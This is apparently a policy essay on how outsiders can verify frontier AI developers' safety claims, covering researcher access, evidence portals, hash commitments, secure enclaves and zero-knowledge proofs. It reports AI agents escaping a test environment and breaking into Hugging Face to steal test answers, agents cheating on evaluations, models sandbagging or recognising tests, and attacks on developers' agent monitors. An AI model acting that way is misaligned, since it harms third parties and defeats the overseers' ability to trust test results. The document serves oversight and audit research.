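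METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it timid. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, in October it said the monitoring was weaker than it looked, and in November it opened its report by disclosing the scale of the redactions. But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. It may have been right to do so, because the models were probably not yet dangerous enough to justify a different verdict. Staying independent will be much harder when METR thinks a company should not release a profitable model.

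Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because their authority comes from the law, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. METR's work depends on such invitations, so it has a reason to avoid upsetting developers even if they pay it nothing. On the Vivli data portal, drug companies pay for the review panel's time but cannot overturn its decisions, which is arguably better than having an unpaid reviewer whom the company can dismiss. A developer could voluntarily make its reviewers harder to dismiss by promising access for a fixed period and explaining publicly if it ended that access early.

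Independence matters even more if AI systems take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August report includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well notice errors that people miss, but it cannot independently review an argument about whether Anthropic's models are hiding something.

### Staff and security

The November assessment took about 28 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) and covered one question about one company. Assessing nine developers this way four times a year would take about 21 full-time people, assuming each works 47 weeks a year. An industry of this size can afford that, but it would cover only one kind of risk. The reviewers would also have to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company has left out, and many people with that expertise already work for a developer.

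More reviewers would also make the system less dependent on one organisation's judgement. Arcadia Impact, a non-profit in London, has reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. It has also held early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Giving two reviewers the same evidence, as Yale did with the spinal-surgery trials, would show how much the conclusions depend on the reviewer.

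Each extra reviewer is another place where secrets could leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

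A reviewer that holds several developers' unredacted reports would be an attractive target for attackers, possibly more attractive than any one developer, and a non-profit is unlikely to match a large company's defences. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what information leaves the company. Having reviewers work on company equipment, as METR's six embedded employees do, achieves this without limiting what they see. But the company may then be able to monitor what reviewers open and whom they talk to, which could discourage its employees from telling them something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

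## Can outside researchers test the models and the evidence themselves?

Outside reviewers judge a document that the developer wrote. A researcher with access to the model can investigate questions that the document doesn't cover, such as whether the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. How much access the researcher needs depends on the claim.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: use of the model, information about it, and time. The paper is for professional evaluators, but its levels of access also fit academic research.

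### How much of the model can a researcher use?

| Access | What the researcher gets | Claim that becomes testable | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | The public product | The product refuses harmful requests | Nothing new |
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the written reasoning and without the filters | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Harmful answers from an unrestrained model |
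| Grey-box | Probabilities of each answer, control over sampling, extra training | Dangerous behaviour is very rare, or stays absent after retraining | The model's size and design; ways around its safeguards |
| White-box | The model's internal workings | The model is not hiding an ability | In the worst case, the model itself |

When a public product refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model may lack the knowledge, its safety training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An inability argument holds only in the first case. A developer can help researchers with black-box access tell these cases apart by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training to refuse. If that version also fails, and its chain of thought shows an attempt to answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge. But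 a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

Grey-box access makes it easier to measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer also reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the researcher can calculate the chance of that answer directly. For a three-word answer whose words have probabilities of 5%, 2% and 10%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A real estimate takes more work because the same answer can be worded in other ways. These probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design to a competitor.

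Grey-box access also lets researchers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. If brief fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the model was probably close to having it already, and the developer's claim that the model lacked the skill was weak.

White-box access includes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can search these for signs that the model recognises a test or is underperforming on purpose. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers have used such methods to find harmful behaviour in openly available models that ordinary prompting did not reveal, but by January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models. A user with this much access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce that risk, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let researchers work through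 a restricted interface or at its offices.

Testing a model with more prompts cannot settle whether it behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's August risk report depends heavily on the assumption that this is not the case, and outside researchers have had the least access to the tools they could use to check this.

### Information and time

Researchers also need information to interpret what they see. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure.

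| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Risky topics included and left out | How much risky material there was, and how much slipped past the filters | The full make-up of the data, with controlled searches |
| Deployment | The model's standing instructions and tools | Settings and non-public tool configurations | The design of the scaffolding |
| Internal tests | Yes-or-no statements about results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
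| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and known types of incident | Error rates and design | The filters themselves, and prompts for attacking them |

A yes-or-no statement from a developer is weak evidence. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is reassuring only if OpenAI had looked for a contradiction and would have admitted finding one. Full transcripts would let METR check, but they might reveal details about pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards.

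Detailed information can't replace access to the model. Even a researcher who has the whole training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) with prompts alone.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The lowest consists of black-box access and mostly minimal information, though they think the EU's code of practice calls for substantial information about safeguards even at this level. The middle level adds fine-tuning and word probabilities, and they consider it "clearly within reach" for developers today. That seems right for a few trusted evaluators but is less obvious for hundreds of academics, because each extra person who can retrain an unfiltered model adds to the risk of misuse.

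Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week or less, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that broke. But during a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one outsiders tested.

### Who gets access now?

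Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their filters to attack, along with design details, documented weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. This information let the institutes aim their attacks at likely gaps instead of guessing.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. It has also attacked the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Another employee later spent three weeks on OpenAI's system with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they also found new vulnerabilities. Attacks like these test a control argument much more directly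 than reading the developer's description of its monitor does.

A serious incident in July 2026 showed how far access still falls short. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thought outside investigators should get after such an incident:

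- use of every model involved, to see whether it would misbehave again in similar situations
- complete transcripts
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, to find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training.

METR also thought it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed.

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was closed to its own researchers too. They could therefore study what the agents had done, but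 not test what the main model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

Evaluators who arrive just before a release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but its point about timing is sound. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly.

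That approach is open to Cotra's objection that companies' claims are too vague to verify. She also points out that when a company reports a good score on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on such tests. A researcher who can search the training data could look for evidence of this, but an evaluator who only works through the company's claims might miss it.

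Most academics get much less access. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programs that give researchers free credits for querying their models, but the credits generally provide the same access to released models that a paying customer has.

### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model without asking the developer, but doing so may carry legal risk. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid trying to get around safeguards, which researchers must do to test them. The developer may close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise to do neither when researchers act in good faith.

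US authorities offer outside researchers partial legal protection. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether research into a chatbot's harmful medical advice, for example, counts as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban.

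More developers should promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, since the promise would place little burden on developers. But it helps only with black-box tests of released products. Researchers who want internal records need the developer's consent or a law that grants access without it.

### A legal right to data in Europe

Social media researchers have seen how easily a company can withdraw voluntary access. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

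Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying systemic risks, such as harm to elections or children. Article 40(12) covers public data, while Article 40(4) covers data that the company keeps private and is the closer model for AI safety evidence.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, on how researchers can get data from platforms under the Act. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides on requests for private data. This regulator is the Digital Services Coordinator of the EU country where the platform is established, usually Ireland. Researchers must belong to an academic institution and be free of commercial interests. They also need plans for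 managing and protecting the data, and must file a separate application for each platform.

The detailed rules for private data took effect on 29 October 2025. By 16 September 2026, the coordinators had approved no requests. They were questioning applicants over several rounds before considering approval. Requests for public data go directly to the companies, whose procedures vary widely. Few researchers had succeeded with these requests. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

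These results don't show that Article 40 has failed, because the first cases under a new law often take longest. But AI developers can release several models in the time researchers have already waited. A similar law for AI would need deadlines for the regulator as well as duties for the companies.

Such a law would also need precise definitions. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", which lets platforms interpret it as aggregated, anonymised datasets prepared in advance. If a law promised researchers "evaluation results", an AI developer could likewise hand over average scores and withhold the transcripts. Researchers also have to request private data without knowing what exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial.

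The Act now covers one AI product, ChatGPT. The Commission added it to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. The law has no category for AI platforms, but ChatGPT includes search functions. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then request data on how ChatGPT affects people in Europe. A request for tests of whether an unreleased model might sabotage OpenAI would probably fail, because the Commission designated a service, not the company's research.

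### What would an AI evidence portal hold?

A controlled-access portal, similar to those for drug trial data, could let researchers examine the records behind a published risk report.

| Record | What a researcher could check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of every attempt | Whether the model really failed, and why | Hazardous answers; weaknesses in safeguards |
| Grading scripts and grades | Whether the developer scored answers properly, and which it excluded | Developers could train later models to satisfy the script |
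| Task sets | Whether the tasks resemble the danger | Hazardous questions; spoiling the test for later models |
| Survey responses from staff | Whether the answers support the summary, and who changed theirs | Colleagues recognising one another |
| Model version, prompts, tools and settings | Whether someone else could repeat the test | Trade secrets |

Survey responses need as much care as patient records. Anthropic's survey had only 16 participants, so a colleague might recognise someone from their job and a single remark. The portal could still show how many participants changed their answers without giving names or job titles.

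#### Following a request

The hypothetical developer whose model completed 4 of 40 long tasks would deposit the records when it published its risk report. The portal would publish an index describing each file without revealing its contents, so that researchers would know what to ask for.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the grading script marked some successes as failures. An independent panel would consider whether the proposed analysis could answer the question. Like YODA, it would accept requests to check a published result. The developer could object only on security grounds and would have perhaps ten working days to do so. A government testing institute could rule on objections, since its staff already handle sensitive details of safeguards. The portal would publish every decision and the reasons for it.

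The researcher would work on a locked remote desktop, or in a supervised room if the tasks were hazardous. They might not need to read everything. If the script had wrongly failed four attempts, reading a random 12 of the 36 failures would give an 82% chance of finding at least one of the four. Correcting all four would raise the model's success rate from 10% to 20%.

Larger investigations need AI to read the transcripts, which is expensive. METR estimated that its work on the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and sometimes found its analyses too generous to the agents. A portal should therefore offer models from different developers, and someone other than the researcher would have to pay for them.

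The researcher could take out counts, new grades and computer code after the portal's staff had checked them. Transcripts would stay inside, apart from short quotations that contained nothing hazardous. The developer should be able to request redactions only for reasons agreed beforehand. Anthropic has described such a limit for its embedded evaluators, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The company may require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The categories have to be truly narrow, or a developer could redact as heavily as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment.

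#### When the developer retires the model

Transcripts remain useful after a developer retires a model, but new experiments require the model itself. The developer could keep an exact copy on its own servers and run approved experiments there for a fixed period. Five years would match California's rule for keeping unredacted safety documents. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise makes later experiments possible but doesn't give outsiders the right to run them.

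Dangerous models are a harder case, because a company may have good reason to shut one down quickly. OpenAI said it had encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face incident, so a copy presumably still exists. Investigators could query it on a computer with no internet connection, which would remove most of the danger that led OpenAI to encrypt it.

### Why can a repeated test give a different result?

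A researcher who repeats a developer's test may get a different score by chance, even if the developer was honest. For example, if a model completes 4 of 40 tasks in one run and 9 of 40 in another, its success rate has more than doubled, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time.

The model may also have changed, since developers sometimes update a released model without changing its name. Even if the model is the same, a small improvement in its tools can change the result substantially. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If better tools raise its success on each step to 98%, it will finish about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A developer that tested with the weaker tools would have published a correct score but underestimated the danger.

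Changes in prompts and grading matter for similar reasons. If one AI model grades another's answers, an update to the grader can raise or lower every score. A newer model may also have been trained on the tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. When a test lets the model use the internet, the websites it visits may have changed or disappeared.

To find out why their result differs from the developer's, researchers need the original model and settings, and have to change one thing at a time. For example, running the old model with the new tools shows how much the tools contributed to the difference. Without stable access to the original model, an outsider who gets a worse result can't tell whether the developer has simply updated the model or had run the test several times and published the result it liked best.

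### What researchers still cannot get

No existing scheme gives researchers a right to see the records behind a safety claim without the developer's invitation. The government institutes and METR see a great deal, but their access depends on agreements with the companies. The Digital Services Act creates a right of access that doesn't require an invitation, but it covers a different kind of evidence and had produced no private data by mid-September. No scheme guarantees that outsiders can run the exact model behind a published result after the developer has replaced it.

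Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what invited, embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A small part of that could probably pay for a portal, which would be most useful if the AI company did not choose who could log in.

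## Can a safety claim be checked without revealing the evidence?

A developer that won't open its records to researchers can still let outsiders verify some facts about those records. For example, it can prove that it hasn't altered a file since a certain date, or that a particular model produced a particular answer, while keeping the file and the model secret. Some of the tools for this are decades old and nearly free, while others became practical for large AI models only in 2026.

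### Fixing the records in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number.

A developer can use hashes to commit to its test records without publishing them.

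1. It adds a long random number to each record and hashes the result.
2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the new ones in pairs, and continues until only one is left.
3. It publishes that last hash with its risk report.
4. When an auditor later asks for a record, the developer hands over the record, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recompute the last one. The auditor checks that the result matches the published hash.

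With a million records, the auditor needs only 20 of the other hashes to check one transcript, so the developer can reveal that transcript and keep the rest private. The random numbers keep outsiders from guessing a record's contents from its hash. Without them, anyone could hash all 41 possible versions of the sentence "the model completed 4 of 40 tasks" and see which one matched.

A commitment like this would have helped in the dispute over Study 329, the paroxetine trial. The investigators added four outcomes, and the re-analysts never received the plan that could have shown when. If the company had published a hash of the plan in the 1990s, it could have released the plan later and proved that the plan was at least as old as the hash.

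The hash doesn't prove that the records were genuine or complete when the developer hashed them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing each of 40 long tasks, so it completes four on average. A developer that runs the whole test five times and commits only to the lowest score will report about two on average. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to its plan, including the number of runs, before testing, and ideally someone outside the company should keep a log of the runs.

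### How many records must an auditor read?

Once the developer has committed to its records, an auditor can check a random sample. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record must sample enough records to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5% or less.

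For a fault rate of 1%, 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 5% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under, so the auditor has to read 299 records. As a rule of thumb, the number of records is 3 divided by the fault rate.

| Share of faulty records | Records to read for a 95% chance of finding one | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When the total number of records is large, it hardly affects how many an auditor must read. An auditor can check a million transcripts for a 1% fault rate by reading 299 of them, and the other 999,701 stay secret. A smaller set requires somewhat fewer, because the auditor never reads the same record twice.

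Sampling works well for widespread faults, such as a grading script that marks some successes as failures, but badly when one record could change the conclusion. If a single transcript among 10,000 shows the model trying to sabotage its developer, the auditor has to read 9,500 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding it. Searching all the records with software makes more sense for that kind of evidence, but it requires access to all of them.

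The developer must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise it can tidy up those and leave the others. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty record they read. An auditor who notices only half of the faulty records needs to read 598 records instead of 299, and one who doesn't understand the test may read every record and find no faults.

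### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A government institute may want to test a company's model with dangerous biology questions but not want those questions in the company's logs, and the company may not want its model on the institute's computers. Even harmless questions lose their value as tests if they leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

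Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't see inside.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, it creates a temporary key and encrypts everything it holds in memory. It destroys the key when it stops.
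3. The enclave hashes the software it is running and signs the hash. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. Both parties review and approve the code that will run the test. Then the developer sends in the model's weights, and the evaluator sends in the questions.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it, and shuts down.

If a developer also wants to hide some of its code, software can check that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows what the hidden code cannot do, which is more than a reader learns from a redacted passage in a risk report.

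#### From five questions to a real model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The test used only five rows from a public set of biology questions and GPT-2, an old public model, in place of secret questions and a secret model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some details also stayed visible. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), and the evaluators could see the model's architecture, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary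 for effective external evaluation* (2025).

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't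 see the model's responses either.

The enclave slows the computing by less than 5%, so speed is no longer an obstacle for a model of this size. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. Larger models will need many connected enclaves, which the team hasn't tried yet. The technical report doesn't give the number of questions or the model's scores, so it's evidence that the method works, but readers can't use it to judge whether Gemini is safe.

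The pilot also required more trust in Google than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Outsiders could not inspect the proprietary part of the model's code or rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration, but a test that could block the release of a profitable model should probably run on somebody else's cloud.

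#### When enclaves fail

Attestation, the signed report on an enclave's software, shows which software is running but not whether it is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two failures in November 2026 at companies that run AI models in enclaves for customers. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers got in through flaws in the software, although the hardware worked as intended. Volunteers had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and had flagged a missing password, but missed the two flaws that made it dangerous.

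Both companies used open-source software, which anyone could inspect. That is an advantage over secret code, but someone competent still has to inspect it, and Miller found that there were almost no professional audits of this software. A developer or institute that relies on enclaves for hazardous questions would have to pay for such audits.

### Proving which model answered

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and it lets a reader check that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data.

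These proofs build on commitments and random sampling. A model performs billions of small calculations to answer a prompt, and an auditor who checked a few hundred at random would almost certainly miss a single wrong one. So the developer rewrites the whole calculation in a redundant form, in which one wrong step spoils a large share of the entries. If it spoils half of them, the chance that 40 random checks all miss it is (1/2)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The developer commits to the entries with hashes, and the hashes determine which entries it must reveal, so it can't pick convenient ones. It also mixes in random numbers so the revealed entries don't expose the model's weights.

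In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that people who query a model can't check which model replied. A company that routes their requests might have substituted a cheaper one, for example. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that evaluators similarly can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

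With FlashProve, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The developer can then attach a proof to any answer, and anyone can use the commitment to check that those weights produced the answer. Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. The figures below come from Pogorelec and from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. A token is a word or part of a word.

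| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Storing a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra computing | About 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally |

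*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it processes 24 requests together, and about a minute when it processes one. At the faster rate, a developer could prove its model's answers to a test of 1,000 short questions in under three hours on a single chip.

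An overhead of 72 to 94 times is too much for a company to prove every answer it serves. But FlashProve generates proofs after the model answers, so a developer could commit to all its answers and then prove only those that an auditor picks at random. Proving 1% of them would increase total computation by 72% to 94%, which is still a lot for a public service but not for a safety test. Researchers including Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, are looking for checks that need less computation.

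The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is a bigger problem for safety arguments. It's enough for a short question and answer, but an AI agent that works for hours may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, and developers' claims about sabotage depend on those long tasks. The limit may rise soon. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

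FlashProve is also unfinished, and Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress". The team proved its main security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that particular weights produced the answer from the prompt. It doesn't show that the developer graded the answer properly, reported every test or gave the model good tools. It also doesn't hide the evaluator's questions. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to turn such proofs into certificates of a benchmark result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* objects that this approach assumes the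 model's owner can see the whole audit. An institute with hazardous questions would still need an enclave to keep them private.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also replace some redactions. The invented developer that used 1.5 times the compute of an older model could commit to both figures and prove that the ratio is below two. Readers would then know that the hidden figures support the claim, but not whether the developer had recorded them correctly. At *AViD Workshop 2026*, research groups discussed proofs of how much computation a developer actually used in training, which would let readers check that too. Nobody seems to have done this for a frontier model yet.

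### What repeated questions give away

An auditor can work out a secret without seeing it by asking enough questions about it. Suppose the invented developer agrees to answer yes-or-no questions about its compute ratio, which readers already know is between one and two. Asking whether the ratio is below 1.5 halves the range, and each further question of this kind halves it again. After ten answers, a competitor would know the ratio to within a thousandth.

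Averages and counts leak information in a similar way. If a researcher asks how many of the 40 long tasks the model completed, and then asks the same about all the tasks except number 17, the difference shows whether the model completed task 17. Each answer looks harmless alone, so a portal that reviews exports one at a time, as the drug-data portals tend to, could miss what they reveal together.

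Adding a little random noise to every answer makes this harder. If the noise is typically about two tasks, it hides a difference of one task. But a researcher who can ask the same question 100 times and average the answers reduces the noise tenfold, to about 0.2 tasks, and can see the difference again.

A query budget limits the total information that answers can reveal. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 20 answers can distinguish among at most about a million possibilities. Everyone with access to the same records has to share one budget, because researchers with separate budgets could pool their answers. The right budget also depends on the secret. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick take up roughly 200 GB, so an enclave that releases a 1 MB result can leak at most 0.0005% of them, but the same 1 MB could hold hundreds of test questions. A budget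 can't protect a secret that is only one bit long, such as whether the monitor misses a certain trick, so the developer has to refuse to answer that question.

The developer can exploit repeated queries too. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Suppose it did the same with a secret test of 200 questions, and each version would score 50% on average. The best of the 27 would score about 57% by luck. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator should limit the number of attempts and publish how many the developer made.

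Limiting the number of questions hinders honest researchers, who need to ask follow-ups. When METR used its checklist with Anthropic, it found a doubtful answer about training only because it asked for details. A researcher limited to 20 questions might have used them all before asking for those details.

### A genuine run of the wrong test

All these tools establish facts about records and computations. A safety argument also depends on whether the test measures the danger and whether the conclusion follows from the results, which the tools can't prove because neither is a computation.

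Study 329 recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", and it would probably still have passed a cryptographic audit. A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed the company's calculations without revealing any patient's data, but it would not have detected the mislabelling.

MLCommons, which made the test questions in Google's pilot, warns that a good result on its benchmark "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test has not identified critical weaknesses. Experts wrote the prompts to be clear and easy to grade, so they differ from what people actually type. The same warning would apply to a proof that Gemini answered them well, even if the test ran in an enclave and every signature was valid.

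A model's behaviour may make the results of a genuine test misleading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found AI agents cheating on its evaluations and advises other evaluators to look for this. If an agent finds the answer to a task instead of solving it, the score is wrong even though the log is authentic. These tools also would not catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. FlashProve could show that evaluators and the public are using the same weights, but the model may still behave differently during a test.

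People usually have to read an argument to find its gaps. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its models were incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). They found new concerns that materially affected how far the argument applied. Proof that DeepMind ran its tests would not have revealed these concerns.

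The tools can still help in judging danger. A model may have memorised public test questions, so secret ones that have never leaked measure its ability better. An enclave can therefore make a test more valid as well as more private. The tools also narrow disputes. If Anthropic had used them to prove the effective compute figures that METR could not verify in 2025, the two could have disagreed only about what the figures meant.

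Some researchers hope to automate part of that judgement as well. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests that two parties agree on an AI model, let it inspect private code inside a closed environment, and release only its verdict. In principle, a model could read a developer's hidden transcripts in the same way and report whether the grades were fair. A one-word verdict would leak almost nothing, but the paper calls the result a "soft guarantee" because the model may make mistakes. METR was able to notice that GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes too generous to OpenAI's agents because METR could read the transcripts too. Nobody could do that if only the verdict left the closed environment.

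## How far does the comparison with drug approval hold?

Drug companies now publish thousands of pages about each new medicine in Europe, so it is tempting to think that AI developers could do the same. That argument relies on five things that are more or less true of drugs:

- The company can bear disclosure, because competitors can't simply use what they read.
- A regulator already holds the full evidence and can demand more.
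- The evidence has a standard form.
- The details are not dangerous in themselves.
- Publication can keep pace with the product.

None of these is completely true of AI, though new rules could make some of them truer.

### Can the company afford to disclose?

A patent gives an inventor about 20 years of exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. Medicines also get data exclusivity. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) explains that, for a fixed period, rivals can't use the original company's trial data to support their own applications. A company that makes a cheap copy of a drug normally relies on the original trials instead of repeating them. During the protected period, it can't use those trials to get its copy approved, even if the full study reports have been published.

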